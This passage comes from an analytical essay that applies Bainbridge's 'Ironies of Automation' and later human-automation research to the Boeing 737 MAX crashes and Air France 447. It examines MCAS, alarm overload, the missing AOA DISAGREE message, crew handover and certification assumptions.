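Automation can also hide a developing failure. Suppose a tank begins to leak and an automatic controller opens the supply valve to keep the level steady. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be too large to handle. Bainbridge said that automatic control can "camouflage" failures this way, and recommended that the automation also monitor what it controls for unusual movements. Engineers had seen it as an advantage of people over machines that human performance declines gradually under strain. Bainbridge did not want designers to copy this. She wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a gradual decline is hard to spot.

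Bainbridge also warned that too many flashing red lights confuse people, and that operators of a large plant need some form of alarm analysis to find the part that has gone wrong. The MAX crews could tell that something had failed but had trouble identifying what it was.

### Experiments on being out of the loop

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what happens when people let a computer decide for them. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, which later failed. The researchers varied how much control participants kept. Those who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure, and keeping more control reduced the loss of awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from active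 to passive processing of information.

Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. In the navigation experiment, automation reduced people's understanding of the facts but not their perception of them. People saw the information but had processed it less, which is close to Bainbridge's idea that working storage consists of conclusions rather than readings.

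A later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), divided a control task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people shared these jobs with a computer in different ways. In normal conditions, they performed best when the computer carried out the actions, but they recovered less well from failures if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Automating the choice of option was associated with better situation awareness and a lower workload, so whether automation makes people less aware depends partly on which job the computer does.

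Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but people had poorer situation awareness and coped worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

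Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether this trade-off occurs outside simple laboratory tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported an experiment in simulated nuclear process control that did not show it. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation it used and to its measure of situation awareness, and pointed out that it did not measure routine performance and perhaps had too little statistical power. They added that the operators' own ratings gave some support to the lumberjack effect.

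The nuclear experiment had low power and could easily have missed a real effect, so its result does not overturn the meta-analysis. But most of the evidence for the effect comes from simpler tasks, and it is still unclear how large the effect is among professionals who know their plant well.

### Why boredom and handover do not explain Lion Air 610

None of these experiments resembles the captain's situation on Lion Air 610. He flew by hand from take-off, the first alarm came as the nose wheel left the runway, and the flight lasted about eleven minutes. He had no time to become bored, and he did not have to take over suddenly from an autopilot. The research applies better to Air France 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected in cruise.

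The captain also seems to have had much of the working storage that a pilot gets from continuous control, since he kept cancelling the MCAS commands for more than five minutes. But he lacked information about the automation. He did not know that one vane was reading 21° too high, that this was causing most of the alarms, or that the aircraft had a system called MCAS.

In slides for a 2000 talk, Endsley treats being out of the loop and not understanding the automation as separate problems. People who are out of the loop have lost track of the system's state, so they are slow to detect and understand a failure. People fail to understand the automation because the system is complex and their mental models of how it works are poor. Paying closer attention would help much more with the first problem than with the second. On Lion Air 610, the captain could have watched every instrument in front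 of him without learning what was moving the stabilizer.

### The alarms on Lion Air 610

KNKT's chronology shows how much the pilots had to make sense of before and after MCAS first acted:

| Time (UTC) | What reached the pilots |
|---|---|
| 23:20:32 | A red-and-black band marking speeds that are too low appears on the captain's display |
| 23:20:35 | The captain's stick shaker starts |
| 23:20:37 | A warning that the aircraft is not correctly set up for take-off sounds briefly |
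| 23:20:44 | The first officer reports a brake warning light and the message IAS DISAGREE (the two airspeeds differ) |
| 23:21:12 | He reports ALT DISAGREE (the two altitudes differ) |
| 23:22:32 | A recorded voice warns that the aircraft is banking too steeply |
| 23:22:33 | The flaps are fully up and the first MCAS command begins |
| 23:23:00 | The voice warns of low airspeed, while both displays show more than 300 knots |
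| 23:23:08 | The bands marking speeds that are too low and too high meet on the captain's display |
| 23:23:17 | The first officer mentions the warning about the column-feel system |

The stick shaker had been running for almost two minutes when MCAS began. Barshi, Degani and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the crew's confusion started before MCAS activated. Immanuel Barshi, a NASA researcher, and his colleagues describe how the take-off would have looked to the pilots. A stall just above the runway is usually fatal. Pilots learn to respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose and adding power, but during take-off this crew had almost no height to lose and the engines were already near full thrust.

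The other instruments soon showed that the aircraft was climbing and its speed was high, which contradicted the stall warning. The pilots may have decided fairly early that the warning was false. They raised the flaps, which reduces lift, and Barshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the captain did not expect a stall. But the stick shaker kept shaking his control column. It normally stops within moments, once the pilot corrects the problem, so few pilots have much experience of flying with it on.

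Barshi and colleagues think fear and anxiety reduced the pilots' working memory. They see signs of this in the first officer, who did not carry out the memory items for unreliable airspeed when the captain asked for them and then struggled to find the checklist. KNKT attributes this behaviour to unfamiliarity with the checklist, citing earlier remarks in the first officer's training record. Both explanations could be true, since a pilot who barely knows a checklist is likely to find it even harder to use when frightened.

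The alarms were also hard to interpret because of how Boeing designed the 737 in the 1960s. The left and right sides of the cockpit have largely separate sensors, computers and displays. If equipment on one side fails, the pilots can switch to the other, but they first have to work out which side is wrong. The airspeed and altitude messages showed only that the two sides disagreed.

Barshi and colleagues think the checklist for unreliable airspeed could have led the crew to the correct display. KNKT is less sure. The checklist's comparison requires a trimmed and steady aircraft, which MCAS made almost impossible. Pilots using it also treat an airspeed as unreliable if it differs from the value in a table by more than 20 knots, but the captain's and first officer's readings were only about 15 knots apart. The crew might therefore not have identified the bad display even if they had finished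 the checklist. The captain of Lion Air 043 had identified his bad display without the checklist and confirmed it with the standby instruments.

The first officer of flight 610 asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. This was sensible but could not settle much, because the altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's own transponder and the speed was measured over the ground, not through the air. The controllers then added to the crew's workload by giving them eight instructions to change heading after they had reported a flight control problem. The pilots had not declared an emergency, and under the local procedures a flight control problem did not automatically count as one. Pilots who later re-enacted the flight in Boeing's engineering simulator found the radio calls distracting.

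Bainbridge's warning about too many alarms fits this record, and Boeing had left most of these alarms out of its tests of the pilots' response. KNKT found several signs of overload, including the captain's short answers and his trouble holding the assigned heading. The alarms made the problem harder to diagnose, but not impossible. The crew of Lion Air 043 faced the same faulty vane and a stick shaker that ran for an hour and a half, and they landed, though their captain later described a sense of panic, mental pressure and difficulty talking over the noise.

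### The missing AOA DISAGREE message

The aircraft's computers had both vanes' readings, and one message, AOA DISAGREE, could have linked most of the alarms to their source. It is supposed to appear when the two vanes differ by at least 10° for 10 seconds in flight. On Lion Air 610 they differed by 21°, so the message should have appeared soon after take-off, but a software error prevented it.

Boeing had included the message as standard on new aircraft of the previous 737 generation since 2006 and specified it for every MAX. But because of a supplier's software, the message worked only on aircraft with a separate angle-of-attack indicator, which airlines could buy as an option. Only about 20% of airlines chose the indicator, and Lion Air did not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, but decided that the missing message did not affect safety and scheduled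 a correction for 2020.

Bainbridge asked who would notice if an alarm system was not working. In this case Boeing noticed that the AOA DISAGREE message was not working, but the pilots did not know. KNKT points out that pilots trained on earlier 737s would have expected the message if the angle-of-attack vanes disagreed. Its absence could therefore mislead them into thinking the vanes were fine.

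Boeing considered the AOA DISAGREE message supplementary information. Its checklist listed possible airspeed and altitude errors but no action for pilots to take. This is a fair reason not to treat the message as a way to stop MCAS. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS could not have inferred from the message that the stabilizer was about to move. But it might have helped them dismiss the stall warning sooner and trust the right-hand instruments, which would at least have left them more attention for the trim.

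The message would probably have made more difference on the ground. KNKT thinks the crew of Lion Air 043 would most likely have reported it after landing. The maintenance procedure for the message requires engineers to check the vanes' readings, which would have exposed the 21° error. The procedures for the airspeed and altitude messages, which the captain did report, contain no such check. Engineers might then have replaced the vane overnight, and flight 610 would have had no false reading.

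### Why pulling the column did not stop MCAS

Pulling back on the column normally stops nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not stop MCAS. A switch under the cockpit floor, at the base of the column, cuts off the electric trim motor when a pilot moves the column against the direction of the trim. On earlier 737s, the switch did this whether the trim command came from the autopilot, the speed trim system or the pilots' own trim switches. Boeing designed the MAX so that the switch had no effect while MCAS was trimming nose-down.

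Barshi, Degani and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, analyse this change with a finite state machine, a diagram of the states a device can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The trim motor is either engaged or disengaged. In the diagram for the older aircraft, pulling the column while the motor is trimming nose-down always takes the motor to the disengaged state. In the diagram for the MAX, the result depends on the source of the command:

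| Source of nose-down trim | Pulling back on an older 737 | Pulling back on the MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' trim switches | Stops the trim | Stops the trim |
| Autopilot or speed trim system | Stops the trim | Stops the trim |
| MCAS | (No MCAS) | Trim continues |

An engineer with the diagram can predict what the motor will do, but a pilot cannot, because the trim wheel turns in all four cases and nothing in the cockpit shows which system is trimming. To the pilot, the same action sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, for no visible reason. Barshi and colleagues call this apparent non-determinism and connect it with the questions researchers heard from pilots when airlines first introduced highly automated cockpits, such as what the automation was doing and what it would do next.

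A light marked "MCAS" could have removed this uncertainty if pilots knew what it meant. The analysis also identifies an inconsistency that the light would not have removed. Pushing the column forward always stopped nose-up trim, even when MCAS commanded it, but pulling back did not always stop nose-down trim, an exception that pilots would have had to remember.

The change may help to explain why the captain of Lion Air 610 at first pulled on the column without using his trim switches. One would expect this of a pilot who was relying on the column to stop the trim, but also of one who simply wanted to keep the nose up. Each command ended after about 10 seconds at most, so a pilot who kept pulling might have thought that pulling had stopped the trim. Nobody has shown that any of the pilots on these flights was thinking about the switch under the floor.

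Barshi and colleagues drew their diagrams after the crashes, when they knew which part of the trim system to examine. Their method would have been more impressive if it had found the problem beforehand, in a design with hundreds of such interactions. But Boeing's engineers had changed the switch deliberately, so they knew about the exception without a new method. They only needed to ask what a pilot used to the older 737 would expect. Endsley made a similar, more general point when she told Congress that design flaws that ignore people's capabilities and limitations often cause accidents.

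Bainbridge covered this problem when she discussed computers that share work with people. She cited research by Enstrom and Rouse showing that a person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise, the two have the same trouble as a human team whose responsibilities aren't clearly divided. This point fits MCAS more closely than her better-known account of the idle operator who has to take over.

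### Who noticed the trim on Lion Air 043

On the flight that landed safely, the first officer was flying when MCAS activated. The captain was reaching down for the checklist handbook when the off-duty pilot in the observer's seat told him that the aircraft was diving. The captain told the first officer to pitch up and retrim, then noticed that the stabilizer moved nose-down by itself after each correction.

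In KNKT's account, the third pilot noticed the descent, while the captain noticed the trim and decided what to do about it. Neither man was flying, so both could look for the cause without also having to hold up the nose. The pilot in control had a poorer understanding of the fault, which seems to contradict the research on being out of the loop. But people in those experiments usually lost awareness when the automation was working well and they had little reason to think about it, whereas everyone in the cockpit of flight 043 knew that something was wrong.

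Bainbridge mentioned evidence for such an advantage. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the emergency was in the aircraft itself. The researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed them to think about other things. On flight 043, the first officer gave the captain some of the same freedom.

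The captain of flight 043 also seems to have prepared better than the crew of flight 610. He had talked to the engineer about the earlier faults and mentioned the new left vane in his briefing before take-off, much like the operators who come into the control room early to get a feel for the plant. The cockpit recording of flight 610 contains no discussion of the previous flight's problems. So the captain of flight 043 had at least three advantages: a warning about the vane, an early switch to the good instruments and a third pilot. It is impossible to tell from one successful flight which of them mattered most.

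Even this captain did not fully understand the fault. In a safety report after landing, he wrote that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction", and suspected that the difference in airspeeds was the cause. MCAS was part of the speed trim system, so he had named the right system without knowing about MCAS. But he was wrong about the cause, because the false angle of attack had produced both the difference in airspeeds and the trim movements. The cutout switches worked anyway, since they stop every kind of electric trim. His misunderstanding helps to explain why his entry in the aircraft's log was so incomplete. The airline's safety department acknowledged his safety report at about 08:30 local time the next morning, two hours after flight 610 had crashed.

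On flight 610, the first officer, who was not flying, had the best chance of noticing the pattern. But he was busy with the checklist and with the radio, which Lion Air's manual assigned to the flying pilot in an emergency. When he had to take over, he could see the instruments but had not been following the trim as the captain had. This takeover fits Bainbridge's account well, except that he had lost track of his colleague's flying rather than a machine's.

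The US guidance on cockpit procedures that KNKT quotes recommends a short briefing on the state of the aircraft at such a handover. Lion Air's manual did not require one, and KNKT could not determine why the captain did not mention the trim. He may have been too busy, or have assumed that the first officer would see the need to trim. Barshi and colleagues think he may also not have realised how much he was trimming, because his hands were on a column that had been shaking throughout the flight. If they are right, he could not have told the first officer how much he was trimming, which was the most important thing to pass on.

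### Autopilot and autothrottle on Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian captain took over from an autopilot that had been flying for only half a minute. He had first tried to engage it 12 seconds after the stick shaker started, and a warning sounded as it disconnected. He tried again 5 seconds later, with the same result, and asked what was going on. The first officer did not answer. The captain's third attempt succeeded at about 1,000 feet above the ground.

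In the BEA's view, the captain should not have been trying to engage the autopilot, because the procedure for a stall warning has pilots disengage it. But it was reasonable to want the autopilot, since it gives an overloaded pilot time to think and MCAS could not act while it was engaged. His attempts therefore do not necessarily show that he depended too much on automation. His mistake was to expect the autopilot to work normally while the instruments disagreed.

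The autopilot was using data from the same broken vane. The false angle of attack had produced a false minimum speed, which the BEA puts above the aircraft's maximum permitted speed of 340 knots. The captain had selected 238 knots, but the autopilot followed the higher figure and lowered the nose to gain speed, moving the stabilizer from 5.6 to 4.6 units. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the aircraft stopped climbing and was descending at about 1,400 feet per minute when the autopilot disconnected. The first MCAS command began 4 seconds later.

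The captain thus took back an aircraft that was already sinking and slightly out of trim. To him, the autopilot's nose-down movement and the first MCAS command may have seemed like one continuous problem. This was a takeover in Bainbridge's sense, and she noted that people need time to switch between monitoring and controlling. But he had been flying by hand until shortly before, so he can hardly have lost his working storage through lack of involvement. The problem was that the autopilot had been targeting a speed that neither pilot had chosen.

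The autothrottle's failure was less noticeable. At 800 feet above the airfield, the autothrottle changed to a mode labelled ARM, as designed. The BEA says that it should then have switched to the mode that manages climb thrust, but that the damaged vane prevented this. The autothrottle stayed in ARM, and the engines remained at take-off thrust. Neither pilot mentioned the mode, and the BEA thinks it highly probable that they never identified it.

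The autothrottle's failure is the clearest example in the three flights of automation that did not fail obviously. The stick shaker gave a loud, false warning, while the only direct signs of the autothrottle's failure were a mode label on a display and throttle levers that did not move. On an ordinary flight, the pilots could have relied on the autothrottle to reduce thrust and would have had little reason to check it. The pilots expressed surprise when the overspeed warning sounded more than a minute and a half after the mode change. The BEA suspects they had lost track of their speed after raising the flaps.

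The crew may also have missed more conspicuous messages. The BEA established from calculations and a simulator test that IAS DISAGREE appeared on both pilots' displays 5 seconds after the stick shaker started, and ALT DISAGREE 2 seconds after that. The first officer had just called out a different warning, about the anti-icing system. Neither pilot mentioned the two disagreement messages, and the BEA concluded that they had most probably not seen them. Silence is imperfect evidence, since the captain of Lion Air 610 trimmed for minutes without mentioning it. But the Ethiopian crew also failed to start the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which suggests that they missed the messages.

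## Air France 447 and other explanations of the MAX crashes

Bainbridge described automation that runs a process for hours and then leaves it to a person at a bad moment. Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board, comes much closer to this pattern than either MAX crash.

### Four minutes over the Atlantic

According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the aircraft had been cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet for about two hours. At about 02:00 UTC the captain left the cockpit to rest, and a second co-pilot, who had been dozing, took his seat. The co-pilot in the right seat remained the pilot flying. He had 2,936 flying hours, and his colleague had 6,547.

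At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected and an alarm sounded. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The automatic thrust control soon disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. The right-seat pilot said he had the controls. He moved his sidestick from side to side, almost to its limits, and within ten seconds had raised the nose to 11°. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed.

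Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds. He read out messages from the central display and told his colleague several times to descend. The right-seat pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. At 02:10:51 the stall warning began sounding continuously. The right-seat pilot selected full thrust and pulled the nose up again, although the left-hand display had by then been showing the correct speed for about 15 seconds. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall.

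When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40°. The stall warning stopped at about that moment, because the computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he seems to have reacted by pulling up. None of the three pilots mentioned a stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28.

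The BEA also simulated the first 50 seconds without any pilot input and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. Losing the airspeed readings did not push the aircraft out of level flight, whereas MCAS pushed the MAX's nose down.

### What the co-pilots had practised

The right-seat pilot had made one landing in the previous 30 days and his colleague two, much like the long-haul first officers in the Airbus simulator experiments. It matters more here that neither co-pilot had trained in hand-flying at high altitude, or in using the unreliable airspeed procedure there. Each had done one unreliable airspeed exercise in an A330 simulator, one pilot four months earlier and the other six. The exercise was set just after take-off, with the normal flight controls and no alarms. Their training had included stall warnings only at low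 altitude, when they were expecting them.

Bainbridge wrote that an operator without practice might set the process oscillating, and the pilot's handling of the roll is a good example. A gust tipped the aircraft to the right as the autopilot disconnected, and his large corrections then kept it rocking from side to side. The BEA describes manual flying at high altitude as non-existent in airline practice, so he had probably never had the skill, rather than lost it. This fits her claim about a later generation of operators, who have only ever watched the automation.

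Poor skill explains his handling of the pitch less well, because he kept the nose up for most of the descent. The BEA suggests that the roll may have absorbed his attention, that he may have been influenced by his wish, before the autopilot disconnected, to climb above the cloud, or that he may have feared the aircraft was flying too fast. Later in the flight, he said he had the impression of going fast, and he moved the thrust levers to idle. If he believed that, he had misunderstood the situation, and more precise control would not have helped.

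The BEA studied 13 other flights on which A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all of them, and the stall warning sounded on nine. The investigators found no sign that any crew had carried out the memory items for unreliable airspeed, and four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. Yet all 13 kept the aircraft within its limits and later got the autopilot back. Those pilots had presumably had no more practice at hand-flying at high altitude than the Air France co-pilots. Lack of practice left them without the correct response, but they could usually manage without it because holding the aircraft roughly steady was enough.

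### The two cases side by side

| Bainbridge's claim | Air France 447 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Operators have to take over suddenly, when something is already wrong | Fits closely | Fits Lion Air 610's first officer and, in part, Ethiopian 302's captain |
| Manual skill fades, or never forms | The pilot overcontrolled the roll in a kind of flying he had never practised | Two pilots trimmed too little, but nothing shows that disuse was the reason |
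| Operators who lack practice have trouble recognising a fault | The co-pilots noticed the loss of airspeed within seconds, but never started the procedure or recognised the stall | One crew took nearly four minutes to use the cutout switches, one took 38 seconds and one never used them |
| Working storage takes time to build up | The captain returned to a falling aircraft without having seen how it got there | Lion Air 610's first officer had not been following the trim |
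| People are poor at monitoring | The crew showed no sign of drowsiness, and had just changed heading after studying the weather radar | The pilots had no long period of monitoring |
| Automation should fail obviously | The disconnection was obvious, but no message said that the measured airspeeds disagreed | The stall warning was obvious, but no message said that the vanes disagreed |
| Designers give too little thought to the tasks they leave | The safety case relied on a quick diagnosis by the crew | The safety case relied on a quick correction by the crew |

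Air France 447 is the better example of takeover and of missing skill. The captain's return is almost a textbook case of lacking working storage, since he had to start from two colleagues telling him that they had lost control and did not understand why. But neither accident gives much support to Bainbridge's claim about monitoring.

The two cases are most alike in the last row. Certification had graded a total loss of airspeed information as "major", the same grade that Boeing gave a false MCAS command in normal flight. The grade was based on the assumption that pilots would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault quickly and find the right procedure. The BEA concluded that the Air France 447 accident had not borne this out. It also pointed out that a crew that fails at the first step is unlikely to reach the second, so the two safeguards can fail together. European test pilots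 later repeated the assessment in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the grade. They may have been right about the typical case, given the 13 crews who coped, but test pilots who know what they are assessing can't show how a surprised crew will react.

### A defect under any crew?

A simpler explanation of the MAX crashes is that MCAS was a defective design. It relied on one angle-of-attack vane, could repeat its commands without limit, and could move the stabilizer so far that the elevators could no longer compensate. On this view, the pilots' skill and knowledge mainly affected how long each flight lasted.

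Unlike Bainbridge's argument, the design of MCAS explains why these crashes happened on the MAX. Older 737s had similar angle-of-attack vanes, the same stick shaker and much the same autopilot, and their pilots had probably lost as much practice at flying by hand, but those aircraft did not have MCAS. The MAX had two fatal crashes within five months, with fewer than 400 aircraft in service.

The Airbus record gives another rough comparison. Of the 14 crews that lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise, on Air France 447 and the 13 other flights that the BEA studied, one lost control. Two of the three crews that met a false MCAS command lost control. If the three crashes had fallen at random among these 17 flights, at least two of them would have been MAX flights only about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are tiny and the MAX crews were much closer to the ground,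 but it suggests that a false MCAS command was harder for pilots to handle than an ordinary difficult takeover from automation.

The two Lion Air flights are the main evidence against the claim that any crew would have crashed with this defect. The pilots' actions could still determine the outcome, so an explanation that omits them is incomplete.

The single-sensor explanation can't be completely separated from Bainbridge's. Boeing accepted the design because it expected pilots to trim out each MCAS command, which illustrates her point that designers of automation still rely on human operators. But an engineer who knew no psychology could have rejected the design simply by refusing to let one sensor control something that could crash the aircraft. The single-sensor explanation is more useful for deciding what to repair first.

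### Automation surprise

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots of highly automated airliners in the 1990s, used the term "automation surprise" for cases when automation does something its users did not expect and cannot readily explain. A common cause is mode confusion, in which a person believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, apply the idea of automation surprise to the MAX. They write that hidden software took over and put the aircraft into a dive, and that pilots had little chance because Boeing and many airlines had insisted that no new training should be necessary.

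Unlike in Bainbridge's account, the operator need not be out of practice or inattentive. A crash at San Francisco in July 2013 shows this. According to Strauch, the pilots of a Boeing 777 reduced thrust by hand on the approach, and the autothrottle changed to a mode in which it no longer controlled the airspeed. The only sign was a small label on a display. The aircraft lost speed and struck the edge of the runway, killing three people. The autothrottle had worked as designed, but Boeing had not told airlines about this feature, and neither the pilots nor their instructors knew of it.

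Air France 447 also involved mode confusion. The flight director bars, which show a pilot where to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times. Before the failure they had directed the pilot to hold his altitude, but when the continuous stall warning began, they were directing him to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. Neither co-pilot had announced the change. The BEA thinks the bars probably influenced him and may have led him to doubt the stall warning.

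"Mode confusion" describes well what happened with the autothrottle on the Ethiopian flight, which stayed at take-off thrust without either pilot mentioning it. The term fits MCAS less well, because the Lion Air pilots had never heard of the system and so could not be mistaken about its mode. The broader term "automation surprise" does fit MCAS. Hollnagel and Dekker go too far when they say that pilots and airlines were never made aware of the software. That was true before the first crash, but by the second, Ethiopian Airlines had Boeing's written description of how a false angle-of-attack reading could affect the trim. Lion Air 043 also counts against their view that nobody in the cockpit could have imagined what was needed.

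Some of this restates Bainbridge, who had written that people need to know which tasks a computer is handling and how. Sarter and Woods add an explanation of how someone can lose that knowledge while fully occupied with the task, and it fits the Lion Air captain better than Bainbridge's explanation does.

### The vane, the logbook and the regulator

KNKT listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610. Five concerned design, certification and pilot information: wrong assumptions about how crews would respond, the acceptance of a single sensor based on those assumptions, the single-sensor design itself, the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training, and the missing AOA DISAGREE message. Three concerned maintenance and reporting: a repair shop miscalibrated the replacement vane, the installation test missed the error, and the previous crew's log entry was incomplete. The last factor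 was that the crew could not manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS commands and the radio calls. KNKT linked this to weaknesses in handling, checklists and communication that instructors had already noted.

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) quotes the KNKT investigator Nurcahyo Utomo as saying that the aircraft would not have crashed if any one of the nine factors had been absent. KNKT's own definition of a contributing factor is weaker, requiring only that its absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. KNKT also said that its list did not rank the factors. The weaker definition is easier to defend. For example, a log entry about the stick shaker might have led engineers to the vane, but they had already worked on the same set of faults twice without finding the cause.

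Maintenance explains why the Lion Air aircraft took off with a false reading two days in a row, which "Ironies of Automation" does not. But maintenance does not explain both crashes, since a bird could have broken the Ethiopian aircraft's vane however well the airline had maintained it. Better maintenance would have made false readings less frequent but no less dangerous when they occurred.

Systems accounts consider a wider range of causes. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed one of the best known, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a problem of control. A regulator sets limits for a manufacturer, a manufacturer for its engineers, and an airline for its crews, and each needs feedback from the level below to know whether the limits are working. An analyst using STAMP asks what each party was responsible for,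 what it believed about the process it controlled, and why its decisions made sense to it. Analysts who have taken a similar approach to the MAX trace the crashes to engineering, regulation and training together, and argue that methods focused on single-component failures miss the interactions between software and people.

Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France crews reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed on long-haul Airbuses, and the airline later found six more in its flight data. Air France and Airbus discussed the airspeed probes at length, and the first batch of replacements reached the airline on 26 May 2009, six days before Flight 447 crashed. Because a procedure for lost airspeed already existed and no crew had lost control, everyone treated the risk to the flight as already addressed. In the BEA's view, the reporting system never revealed that crews were not using the procedure.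 "Ironies of Automation" explains why a crew might not use it, but not why the industry failed to notice as such cases accumulated.

The MAX had similar breaks in feedback. Boeing apparently never gave the FAA the slow-reaction finding, and Lion Air acknowledged the safety report too late. Managers and regulators were arguably out of the loop themselves. STAMP analyses of organisations share a question with Bainbridge's work on control-room operators: whether the person in charge has an accurate picture of the process.

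The systems approach has a drawback, which is that almost everything near an accident counts as part of the system. An analyst who knows the outcome can find poor feedback at every level, and the method offers no way to tell which failure mattered most. Blaming the defect in MCAS is a cruder explanation, but it gives a more specific prediction, that with a sound MCAS both aircraft would probably have landed despite all the other failings.

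### Did anyone supervise MCAS?

A critic could object that Bainbridge's argument does not apply to MCAS. She wrote about automation that replaces an operator and leaves the operator to monitor it. MCAS was a handling aid that acted only while a pilot was flying by hand, and nobody had asked the pilots to monitor it. Hollnagel and Dekker describe its purpose as smoothing out a difference between the MAX and earlier 737s for certification.

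Much of this objection is right, since neither boredom nor a sudden takeover explains the Lion Air captain's difficulties. The MAX crashes don't show that pilots have become passive watchers of their autopilots. Air France 447 supports that claim better, though even there the evidence on monitoring is limited.

But the objection does not affect Bainbridge's claims about designers. Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to notice a false command and cancel it, which amounts to supervision. Boeing had not told them they had this job. Bainbridge's remarks about people and computers sharing a task also apply, because they do not assume that the person is idle.

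Hand-flying and automation are less distinct than the objection implies. On Air France 447, the flight control computers moved the stabilizer from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute, in response to a pilot who was flying by hand and pulling back on the sidestick. That automation reinforced the pilot's input, whereas MCAS opposed it, but in both cases software moved the largest control surface on the tail during what pilots call manual flight. Bainbridge's division between people who control and people who monitor does not obviously cover this. The MAX exposes this gap in her argument, and research on automation surprise fills it better than a looser reading of her paper would.

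### What would count against the ironies?

The other objection is that the ironies are so general that any accident seems to confirm them. A poor performance by the operator seems to show that automation has taken away the skill, and a good one seems to prove how crucial the human contribution is.

Strauch's review partly supports this worry. He matches a series of accidents to Bainbridge's claims, and some of the matches are impressive. On a cruise ship whose automatic steering was making wide turns, the second mate switched to manual control and turned the wheel in ever larger swings until the ship heeled by 24° and 298 people were injured. This is very close to the oscillation Bainbridge described. But Strauch selected accidents and did not compare them with takeovers that went well. His list can show that her mechanisms occur, but not how often, or whether practised operators would have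 done better.

The matching of accidents to ironies is also flexible. Strauch uses Air France 447 to illustrate confusing alarms and the limits of simulator training, though it would illustrate sudden takeover or missing skill at least as well. He also discusses a turboprop that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. Its captain had failed two flight examinations before qualifying and usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. His skill had been weak from the start, so the case is not evidence of skill decay. Strauch uses it to propose a new irony, that automation can hide poor performance. That may well be true, and the Lion Air first officer's record raises the same possibility. But if a case that doesn't fit an old irony becomes the basis for a new one, no accident can count as evidence against the list.

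Hollnagel and Dekker widen the idea further by defining an irony as a solution that makes a problem worse, and they find ironies in training, procedures and design as well as automation. They argue that engineers treat human variability as a fault to remove, even though workers' adjustments make imperfect designs usable. In one of their examples, anaesthetists had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before every operation to make it useful. Lion Air 043 fits this argument well, since its captain went beyond his checklists and an off-duty pilot helped without an assigned role. Hollnagel and Dekker also identify an assumption that Bainbridge did not discuss explicitly, that a machine can replace a person in one task without changing anything else.

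Their definition is looser than Bainbridge's, which requires a result directly opposite to what would be expected. Showing that a solution made a problem worse requires knowing how bad the problem was before, and they seldom give that comparison. MCAS meets the stricter definition because Boeing added it to make the MAX handle like its predecessors, and it created a handling problem that no earlier 737 had.

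Accident rates do not show whether Bainbridge was right. Strauch notes that two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States in 1983, and that such accidents had become rare by the time he wrote, while automation spread. Bainbridge implied that when a takeover becomes necessary, people who have been monitoring will handle it worse than people who have been in control. She did not predict that automation would make flying more dangerous, and it can prevent many more accidents than failed takeovers cause. Testing her claim requires counting takeovers, including the successful ones.

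Her opening claim, that a more advanced system may depend more on its operator, is hard to refute because of the word "may". The narrower claims are different, and each could fail:

- **Manual skill.** If pilots with little recent hand-flying controlled an aircraft as precisely as those with a lot, she would be wrong. The experiments on 737 and Airbus pilots put this to the test, and she could have lost.
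- **Working storage.** If people who had been controlling a process handled its failures no better than people who had been watching, this claim would fall. The simulated nuclear plant experiment was a result of roughly that kind, though too weak to decide the question.
- **Designers' expectations.** If crews usually responded to rare failures as the safety assessments assumed, her criticism of designers would lose much of its force. The 13 Airbus flights point both ways, since the crews kept control but did not follow the procedure.

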